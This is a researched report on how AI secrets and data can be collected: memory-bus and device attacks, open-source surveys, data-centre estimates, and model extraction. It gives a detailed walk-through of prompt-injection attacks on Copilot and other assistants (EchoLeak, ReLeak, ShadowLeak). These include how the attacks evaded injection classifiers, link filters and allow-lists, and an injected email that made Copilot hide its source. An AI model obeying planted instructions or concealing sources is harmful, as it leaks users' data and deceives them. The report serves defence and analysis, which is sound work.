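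*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD announced it planned no fix, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel takes the same view and told them that an update could not change the encryption in existing processors. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte.

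The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it leaves out customers who bought the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. Some of them now also check where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to establish that a protected machine is running in a data centre, and some customers accept only specific processors that they know are in a safe place.

### Devices that leave their owner's control

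Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that smart cameras, drones and vehicles often operate where strangers can reach them. Someone who captures one has all the access that the laboratory experiments require, and may not need a probe. In phones and many small AI computers, the main processor and the accelerator share one memory. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) loaded three models onto a Jetson AGX Xavier, looked up where the weights were in memory, and copied them byte for byte.

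This required administrator rights but no software flaw. The owner of a development board has those rights from the start. Someone who captured a locked phone or a carefully designed weapon would have to obtain them first, or bypass the operating system and read the memory chips directly.

Naskar proposes keeping only encrypted weights in the shared memory and decrypting them in 64-byte pieces on their way into the accelerator. The manufacturer burns a different private key into each device's chip, and the developer encrypts each model's key for one particular device. Anyone who captured a device and copied its memory would get unreadable data that no other device could run. Existing memory encryption works in pages of 4,096 bytes, so fetching 128 bytes of weights can mean moving 32 times as much data as necessary. Naskar estimates that the new design would reduce memory speed by 1.6%, but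 nobody has built it, so the estimate is based on a model and measurements on other chips.

A captor can still use a device whose weights are encrypted. They can show a captured drone thousands of images and, if they find where it outputs its results, learn what it recognises and misses. They can also measure the chip's emissions, which Naskar's design doesn't address.

A list of parts from a drone captured in war can identify the chip and perhaps its supplier, but it doesn't show that anyone has read the model. That would take more specific evidence, such as the weights themselves, the types of object the model recognises, or tests of its mistakes. The laboratory results can't substitute for such evidence, because Naskar, Horvath and colleagues, and Kurian and colleagues all used equipment they controlled. An army that recovered a working model would have good reason to keep it secret, since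 the enemy could replace the model once it knew. Public reports are therefore a poor guide to how often armies recover models.

### Inside a guarded data centre

Very little of the work on emissions applies to a data centre. The near-field attack on a GPU needs a bare chip, inputs the collector chooses and many thousands of repetitions. A data-centre GPU sits under a cooler and handles many customers' requests together. Horvath and colleagues note that even on a desktop graphics card, removing the cooler could make the card overheat and shut down. The 288 weights in their experiment are a tiny fraction of those in a leading model, which has hundreds of billions or more.

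The far-field experiment used only one graphics card. In a server hall, an antenna would pick up emissions from many chips running at similar frequencies inside metal racks. Anyone who could keep an antenna a metre from the right server for two million measurements would probably have easier ways to get the weights.

Measuring power through software is more plausible because it needs no physical access. Intel and Nvidia provide tools for reading their chips' power use, and *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* cites studies that used these tools to work out a model's design. But the collector must already be running a program on the machine, and the operator can restrict who sees the readings.

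The memory-bus attacks are the most relevant to data centres. TEE.fail fits the $1,000 budget that RAND gave its weakest class of attacker, but it requires the access of a trusted insider. Guards, cameras and locked racks make such access harder to get, so *TEE Anchor* counts well-guarded cloud sites as more resistant. A developer who rents from a little-known provider, or through a marketplace where anyone can offer a server, cannot count on these protections, so a valid attestation is no longer enough to show that the machine is protecting the model.

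## Security tests of AI assistants that can read their users' files

If an AI assistant can read its user's email, a collector on another continent may be able to attack it knowing only the user's email address, whereas most attacks on chips and memory require someone near the machine. Since 2024, researchers have demonstrated such remote attacks on several commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams.

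### What an assistant brings together

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, software searches the user's material for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes an answer. The search covers the mailbox, stored files, the organisation's internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

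Suppose the pipeline lawyer asks the assistant how the negotiations stand. The prompt may then contain the draft contract, an email in which the client names its highest price, and a colleague's doubts from a group chat. The assistant has already gathered what a thief with the lawyer's password could find only by knowing what to search for.

The prompt may also contain text from strangers. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey only some of them, but the model won't always do so, and a sentence in an email can still affect the answer as if the user had written it. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by sending commands and data separately. Checking that each input has the expected form also helps with databases,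 but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that such checks don't work reliably on ordinary language, which has no fixed form.

In indirect prompt injection, a collector plants instructions in material the assistant reads. The assistant carries them out with the user's access rights, so the collector doesn't have to log in.

### Three conditions for a theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI assistant: the assistant can read private data, it takes in content an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

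A rival bidder who emails hidden instructions to the pipeline lawyer needs all three conditions to steal the client's highest price. If the assistant can't open the lawyer's files or mail, it may obey the instructions but has nothing worth sending. If it reads only documents that the lawyer's own firm wrote, it never sees the instructions. If it can't contact the outside world, the price may appear in an answer on the lawyer's screen but doesn't reach the bidder. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but an assistant with no outside connection could still give the lawyer a false summary.

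It is hard to be sure that a condition is absent. Content from strangers includes shared documents, web pages and bug reports as well as email. Ways to send data out include anything that makes a computer request a web address, because the address can carry text. If an answer includes a link to a picture on the bidder's server, the lawyer's browser requests it automatically, and the server records the full address even if no picture exists there. That address could include the client's price.

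### EchoLeak

In February 2024 a researcher found a way to steal email through Copilot, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). A malicious email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the victim had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In January 2025 Ravia's team at the security company Aim discovered EchoLeak, an attack that did not require a click.

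The team assumed the attacker had no account at the victim's company and no access to Copilot, and could only send an email. The attack had to get past four safeguards.

1. Microsoft ran a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming text. The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. The filter missed a less common way of writing the same link, which also worked for pictures.
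3. The browser would load pictures only from a list of approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own. The team found a Teams service on the list that would fetch any outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft.
4. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email told its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

The email also had to turn up in Copilot's search. A short message on one subject would match only a few questions, so the researchers sent a long one with sections on many office topics, such as leave and staff training. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but doesn't say how often.

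In Reddy and Gujral's account, EchoLeak works only after the victim asks Copilot a question that brings up the attacker's email. Press reports made the attack sound more automatic, with SiliconANGLE (2025) relaying that Copilot's own processing was enough to set it off. Someone who uses the assistant every day could easily meet this condition, but the collector can't choose the moment or the subject. The attack could reach only what was in the model's context at the time, not the whole mailbox. That context held the conversation so far, the passages Copilot had retrieved and some names it had loaded in advance. The attacker couldn't see any of this, so the email included an instruction to pick out the most sensitive item.

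Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, and published an advisory on 11 June. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to stop the attack before then. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded pictures from outside content, and customers reportedly gained options to keep external messages out of some of its work.

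*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Such scores combine how easy an attack is with how much damage it could do, but don't estimate how often anyone has tried it.

Nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak. Ravia wrote that Microsoft had "confirmed that no customers were affected", whereas SiliconANGLE reported only that Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation. The second statement is weaker and easier to support, because an attack designed to leave nothing on the victim's screen might also leave little in the logs. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is right in that the product was in use, but the theft took place in the researchers' own demonstration. A vulnerability report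 of this kind shows that access was possible until the vendor closed the gap, not that an intelligence service or anyone else used it.

### New ways out in 2026

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. The attacker's instructions were in a link to the search page, which the victim had to click. Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, published a notice about the flaw. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that the attack could reach emails, stored files and one-time login codes, and that phishing filters might miss the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. Varonis called the flaw critical. Microsoft rated it medium, at 6.5, because the victim had to click the link, and has since fixed it, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot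 Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). The Next Web reported that the researcher who found SearchLeak had earlier used a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and that the business version's extra safeguards didn't stop SearchLeak.

The EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, tested Copilot again the same summer. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), presented on 3 December, describes three new attacks that needed no click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that all three began like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when the victim asked an ordinary work question. The attacks differed in how the data got out.

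| How the data left | What contacted the collector's server | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a picture in Copilot's answer | Microsoft's Bing service | 15 November |
| A link inside an Office or PDF file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing of the file | 11 November |
| Program code that Copilot ran | The supposedly isolated environment that ran the code | 17 September |

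Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the code flaw stayed open for four to seven weeks after the report and the others for roughly 12 to 16. Cato knows of no customer attacked this way. Its researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and benefits from such a verdict, but the record partly supports it, since Microsoft's injection filter failed in 2025 and again against all three attacks in 2026. In the meantime, Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code, and each new ability gave attackers another way to get data out.

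### How often the attacks succeed

The success rate of a finished attack is a poor guide to the average attempt. In 2025, a team demonstrated ShadowLeak, in which a hidden message in a Gmail inbox made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out personal data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the attack's success rate as 100% in repeated controlled tests. That figure shows that the finished attack was reliable on the product as it then stood, but it excludes the versions that failed during development.

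Tests that allow a fixed number of attempts are more informative. Anthropic published such figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The much lower measured rate for a hundred suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. A collector who has failed twenty times against one assistant may therefore do better to try a different one.

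These results are a year old, and newer models may resist attacks better. The benchmark also tested models without many of the protections vendors add to finished products, such as link removal and lists of approved addresses. A real attacker has to get past those protections too, and the attacker's email has to come up in a search. But sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, and the collector may need only one to succeed.

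### Attempts outside the laboratory

In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda found phishing emails that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a message for the human reader (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Two months earlier, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. Both reports are evidence that attackers intend to use this method, but neither shows that an assistant obeyed hidden instructions and handed over data.

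An attack on Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, led to a real theft, according to AgentWiki, a secondary source. An AI program sorted incoming bug reports on GitHub, and it could run commands and had access to secrets. An attacker put instructions in the title of a report and used the program to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Somebody then used them to release a malicious version. All three of Willison's conditions were present, but nothing in the account suggests that an intelligence service was involved.

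### Passwords, browser extensions and suppliers

A collector who wants old conversations has simpler options, such as using a stolen login, because most chat services keep a history that anyone who logs in can read. An infostealer is a malicious program that copies saved passwords and login cookies from an infected computer. A login cookie marks a user as already logged in, so a thief who has one may also be able to skip the second login step. In 2023 the security company Group-IB counted about 101,000 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins in data that criminals had traded over the previous year. The count doesn't show how many buyers opened an account or read the conversations. Criminals took most of these logins in bulk with other data from the computers, but an intelligence service can buy from the same markets.

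Browser extensions can read conversations as they happen. Transport encryption protects a message only until it reaches the browser, which displays it as readable text, and many extensions have permission to read the pages a user opens. Around the end of 2025, OX Security reported two Chrome extensions, with about 900,000 users between them, that copied ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and sent them out every half hour. Such extensions get the full text, while passive network observers have to infer the topic from packet sizes. The user figure measures exposure, since it counts people who installed the extensions rather than conversations that anyone read.

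An AI company may pass customer data to suppliers that measure website use or answer support requests, and a break-in at one of these suppliers can expose people who have never heard of it. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier, had exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. OpenAI said the data included no conversations or passwords, but a list of who builds on its models would still help a collector choose whom to approach. A malicious version of a coding tool, as in the Cline case, is more dangerous because it runs on the customer's own machine.

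Indirect prompt injection can also expose a user's chat history. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) described an attack on xAI's assistant Grok that leaked users' full histories without the user clicking anything. The attacker would get much the same access to those chats as someone who had stolen the user's password, and changing the password wouldn't stop the attack.

### Which defences hold

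The surest protection is to give the assistant less access. If the lawyer's assistant can open only the folder for one contract, a successful attack can't reveal anything about other clients. According to AgentWiki, researchers at Meta turned Willison's three conditions into a "Rule of Two", under which an agent may meet at most two of them in one session and mustn't act on its own if it needs all three. An email assistant already meets two, because a mailbox holds private information and messages from strangers, so it would have to ask before sending anything out. Asking helps only if the person who approves the request can see what it contains, and people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

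The rule also depends on sessions being separate. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, from August 2026, covers CoSnitch, an attack that Varonis found and Microsoft has since fixed. The attack planted material in the assistant's long-term memory, so an instruction that arrived in one session could take effect in a later one. A strict version of the rule would therefore have to treat stored memories as untrusted content.

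Separating data from instructions addresses the underlying weakness, but the methods in common use only reduce it. A developer can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow commands inside them. A classifier can look for suspicious wording, but EchoLeak got past one by reading like office mail. The Grok attack's instructions arrived encrypted and the model decoded them in its own workspace, so a filter that read only the incoming text would not recognise them. Reddy and Gujral also propose access control based on where text came from. Ordinary software, not the model, would track which passages came from outside and block certain actions while those passages were in the prompt. An attacker couldn't get around such a rule with clever wording. The drawback is that the assistant couldn't, for example, answer a client's email using the firm's own files without someone's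 permission.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave works even when the model has already obeyed the attacker. Amazon fixed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links at all, according to *Trust No AI*. Vendors that allow some connections have had more trouble. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on the software company Atlassian's assistant that sent out project records and internal documents despite the organisation's restrictions on web search. EchoLeak and two of the ReLeak attacks used Microsoft services that the browser or Copilot trusted, and those services contacted the outside address themselves. A list of approved addresses is therefore only as secure as the least secure service on it. Customers can do little about this themselves. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring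 its own network could not have seen anything unusual.

Deleting conversations sooner limits the damage from a stolen password. If a service deletes them after 30 days, a thief who logs in once gets a month of questions instead of several years' worth. A thief who stays logged in, or an extension that copies each conversation as it happens, will still collect everything from then on. Deleting chats also doesn't protect the mailbox and files that the assistant can search, which in a law firm may go back decades.

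## Surveys of what AI developers and users expose in public

Collectors can learn a good deal about AI systems without attacking anything, by using information that developers published, users shared or employees forgot to restrict. Collecting from unprotected databases is a borderline case of open-source collection, since anyone can reach them but copying their contents may still be illegal.

### How harmless facts combine

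Imagine a company called Tarnfield Robotics, which sells drones for inspecting crops. Over one year, four things become public:

- A job advert asks for an engineer who has worked with images of the sea and with Nvidia's Jetson boards.
- Two employees publish a paper on picking out small boats in bright glare.
- A programmer's commit, a saved change to a public code repository, includes the name of the downloadable vision model that Tarnfield's software loads.
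- A manager tells a conference that the next product must work for days without a radio link.

None of these mentions a customer. Together they suggest a drone that looks for boats on its own, and they identify its chip and the model it runs. A collector could buy the same board, download the same model and look for images that fool it. The paper and the commit also include people's names, which could help a collector decide whom to approach.

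The customer is harder to infer. Suppose the collector starts with odds of 1 to 50 that Tarnfield is working for a navy. The advert is five times as likely to come from a company with a naval customer as from one without, the paper four times and the remark about radio links five times. (All these figures are invented.) If the clues are independent, the new odds are:

1/50 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. But the advert and the paper may come from the same project, perhaps for a sea rescue charity. If so, the paper adds little to the advert, and without its factor of 4 the probability is only 33%. A collector who searches hundreds of documents for signs of a navy will also find a few by chance.

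There is little public evidence on how often collectors do this. SANS, which trains security staff, advertises a talk by a US counterintelligence professional on how open data can reveal links between projects, associations among staff and how an organisation acquires technology. The abstract refers to real experience but describes no case. It recommends that organisations search for information about themselves as a collector would. At Tarnfield, somebody would have to read the advert, the paper, the commit and the talk together, although four different people probably approved them. Removing details also causes a problem, because a vague advert attracts the wrong applicants.

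### Two leaks that supported each other

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left unpublished files open to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the system holding the company's website content made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone with the technical knowledge could request files from it without logging in. A Cambridge researcher found close to 3,000 of the unpublished files. Many were discarded images and logos, but others described an unreleased model and a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic closed public access after Fortune contacted it, and blamed human error.

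Days later, Anthropic released a version of its coding tool, Claude Code, that included the original source code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company confirmed a packaging mistake, which exposed no customer data or passwords. The release did not include the model weights either. The code did show how the tool's "harness" works, which is the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it does. A competitor could use this to improve its own product.

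The draft blog post in the first leak described a model, codenamed Capybara, that was larger and more expensive than anything Anthropic then sold. A draft may describe a plan that the company has since dropped, but a security researcher who reviewed the leaked code for Fortune found further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch Capybara. The researcher also inferred that the model might come in a fast and a slow version. This information soon lost its value, because by April the model, now called Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing simulated attacks. Details of the harness could remain useful for longer.

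Nolan points out that AI coding tools make such discoveries easier because they can search large collections of public files and detect naming patterns a person might miss.

### Databases and servers without passwords

Fortune (2025) reported in January that Wiz, a cloud security company, had found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "within minutes" of starting to look. The database required no password and contained a large volume of chat history and internal data. Wiz said a visitor could have taken full control of it, which would have allowed sabotage as well as collection. Others could presumably have found the database as quickly, though Wiz's discovery isn't evidence that anyone did.

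Researchers can look for such mistakes across the whole internet with a scanner, which sends a short request to a very large number of addresses and records which ones answer as a particular program would. For *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that maps machines on the internet, to look for Ollama, a free program for running downloadable models on one's own computer. By default, only software on the same computer can reach Ollama, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

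Over 293 days, the scanners made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scanners averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so if they recorded each open server once a day, only about a seventh of the servers were open on an average day. The other figures fit this assumption. Some 13% of the servers produced nearly 76% of the observations, or about 240 each, while 36% appeared only once.

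Duplicates may inflate the total, because many home internet connections change address from time to time and a scanner that identifies servers by address would count the same computer again. SentinelLABS does not explain how it allowed for this. It also does not report checking for honeypots, which are decoy servers that security researchers run to observe attackers. Honeypots tend to stay online because their operators want visitors. A thousand that stayed online would make up less than 1% of all the servers in the survey but more than 4% of the 23,000 or so that appeared most often.

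Most of the servers ran models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, whose weights anyone can download, so a collector would gain little by copying them and more from any documents connected to the server. SentinelLABS warns that a stranger could ask a server with such documents to summarise a project's plans, but it inferred these connections from the kinds of model installed and didn't count servers that actually gave out documents. Over 48% of the servers surveyed advertised "tool-calling", the ability to request actions from other software, though a model can have this ability without its owner having connected it to anything.

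A collector would also struggle to tell who owned a given server. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19% of its data, depending on the method, and many of the servers were on home connections. An intelligence service would probably find most of them uninteresting, although criminals could still use them as free computing power. Owners can prevent both collection and criminal use by keeping the default setting or requiring a login.

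### Conversations that users shared

Most chat services let a user share a conversation by creating a copy at its own web address. The user normally intends it for a colleague or friend, but a search engine may index the page. If the pipeline lawyer shared a contract summary this way, a rival bidder might find it by searching for the pipeline's name.

In 2025 a researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and Google had indexed. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that they included discussions of confidential contracts and what appeared to be the texts of non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI withdrew the feature that made these chats searchable, calling it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Sharing features at other companies also exposed conversations. Fortune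 (2025) reported that xAI's Grok had no warning that shared chats could become public, and that Meta's AI app published shared chats in a public feed.

Some copies remained public after the pages were removed from search results. OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index, but Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports a larger number in the same archive, from several chatbots. These collections probably overlap, so adding the three numbers would count many conversations more than once.

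The problem returned in July 2026, when shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's search results. According to Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026), many of the links still worked for anyone who already had them. Claude conversations are private unless the user shares them, and each shared link opens only that conversation.

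All these collections consist of chats that someone chose to share, perhaps publicly in some cases, so they are a poor sample of what people ask AI models, and their totals don't show how many secrets leaked. Providers can tell search engines to ignore shared pages and can make links expire, but neither measure removes copies that archives or collectors already have.

### Customer details from a supplier

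Users have even less control over what a provider's suppliers hold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, the intruder who took details of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, in November 2025 began by sending fraudulent text messages to Mixpanel's employees. Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 November, but OpenAI could not see whose details were affected until Mixpanel gave it the data on 25 November.

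These records were stolen, but they are the kind of material that open-source collectors combine. OpenAI listed names, email addresses, approximate locations, organisation IDs and referring websites among the data. A collector could group the records by organisation to learn who at a company builds on OpenAI's models, and in which cities. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the attack.

### Measuring a data centre from above

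Developers cannot hide their largest buildings. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a database of big AI data centres, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it estimates what is inside them:

1. Researchers find a site through news, company statements, permits or satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.
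2. They check for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.
3. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat the units can remove.
4. They convert this into IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, and divide by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need.

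The last step uses two formulas:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI sets the overhead in the second formula at 1.74. A building with 174 megawatts (MW) of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would therefore hold about 100,000 chips.

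Permits can be used to check the model's estimates. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit implies 211.7 MW.

That is an unusually good result. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. When Epoch AI compared the model with other evidence, such as known chip numbers, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But the researchers had adjusted the model using those same values, so this is not an independent test. According to a further analysis, an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For the building with 100,000 chips, that gives a range of roughly 71,000 to 140,000 chips,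 assuming the chip type is right.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The type of chip also matters, but satellite images don't show it. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the company is thought to have received by the time the building opened. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*, the latter covering a site in Inner Mongolia. It gives computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same performance.

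| | Google, Omaha | Huawei, Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| IT power in late 2026 | 237 MW | 170 MW |
| Capacity in late 2026 | 199,000 | 81,000 |
| Capacity per MW | 840 | 476 |
| Projected IT power in 2028 | 395 MW | 351 MW |
| Projected capacity in 2028 | 904,000 | 141,000 |
| Projected capacity per MW | 2,289 | 402 |

In 2028 the two sites would use similar amounts of power, but Google's would have more than six times the computing capacity. An analyst who judged them by their cooling equipment would miss almost all of that difference. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's current capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

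Satellite images can also help show whether a building is in use. In Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, researchers judged one Horinger building operational partly because some of its cooling fans had coloured blurs. Some satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan shows up as a coloured blur.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The database misses many sites below 100 MW, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Permits reveal plans that images can't show, but some authorities don't put them online, and companies change their plans. Often nobody outside the companies knows which developer rents a building, or how much of it.

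### Who else needs this information

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the database was built for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. Companies buy similar information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says the research company SemiAnalysis sells its own data centre model, which also uses satellite images. Taking Epoch AI's work offline would therefore inconvenience residents and academics more than a state with its own satellites.

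Permits serve a public purpose too. Data centres usually need air quality permits because their diesel generators pollute, and neighbours can't check the pollution if the number of generators is secret. Published papers and code let other researchers test a result. Much of the research on leaks from traffic, caches and chips used open models, and its publication gave providers a reason to fix their services.

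States could use the same evidence to check agreements with each other. Suppose two governments agreed to limit every AI data centre to 500 MW of IT power, and an analyst estimated that one site had 600 MW. With Epoch AI's margin of error, the true figure could be 430 MW. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the estimate would have to reach 700 MW before the analyst could be about 90% confident of a violation. Estimates closer to the limit would need an inspection, and satellite images could show where to send inspectors.

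### Can mutual observation deter a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals who can observe one another's AI projects may deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that built it first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait. They could do so because huge data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

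Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument about sabotage depends on states being able to notice dangerous AI projects and leave alone data centres that only serve customers. They don't want states to rely on espionage alone. They expect the threat of sabotage to give each side leverage to demand inspections, which they compare to the unarmed flights over other members' territory allowed by the Open Skies Treaty. They suggest that an AI system could in future examine a site's code and report only whether the site is complying, without revealing its secrets to inspectors.

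AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could see enough of each other's AI projects for deterrence to work. Chips and buildings are visible, but a better training method may not be. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less infrastructure than leading US models. A government might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Progress could be too fast and spread across too many laboratories for spies to follow, and each side could spread false information about how far it has got. An intelligence service with enough access to monitor a rival's project may also be able to steal the work and speed up its own country's project.

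One of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised MAIM makes a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The researcher finds it hard to imagine intelligence on AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, especially when there is no obvious point at which to attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, and that inspections and clear warnings would reduce them. They add that most projections give rivals months or years to react once AI systems start doing AI research by themselves. Their reply answers the charge that deterrence creates the danger, but it doesn't make the available intelligence more reliable.

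The two sides disagree about how a threatened state would behave. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to accept inspections to avoid sabotage, and would treat a refusal combined with heavy fortification as a warning. But a government that thought it could finish its work before anyone noticed would have good reason to hide it. Satellite images can reveal a new building, and perhaps its power supply, but not what the chips are computing. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, and detecting that would take inspectors or spies with access to the developer's systems.

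## Extraction by querying: what providers' logs and government advisories show

Anyone with an account can query a developer's models. With enough queries, a collector can obtain an exact copy of some of a model's weights or train a second model to imitate the first at chosen tasks. Researchers call both model extraction. Neither produces the complete set of weights that an intruder in the developer's network could copy.

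### Recovering part of a model exactly

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The final layer multiplies this by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a list z with one score for every token in the vocabulary:

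z = W h

A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but the hidden vectors of these two models had only one or two thousand numbers. The lists of scores can therefore vary in far fewer independent ways than they have entries.

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. W then has two columns, say (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3), and every list of scores is a mixture of them. Three prompts might produce these lists:

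- (2, 1, 5, 5)
- (1, 3, 5, 10)
- (4, 7, 15, 25)

The third list equals the first plus twice the second. A collector who has never seen W can notice this, and will find that every further list is also a mixture of the first two. The rank is the smallest number of lists that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here it is two, the same as the length of the hidden vector.

With a real model, the collector gathers a few thousand lists and finds where the rank stops growing. Carlini and colleagues found that it stopped at 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The collector can also recover W from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

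The API returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token so they could steer the model's word choice. The team could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising different tokens in turn. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden vector and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

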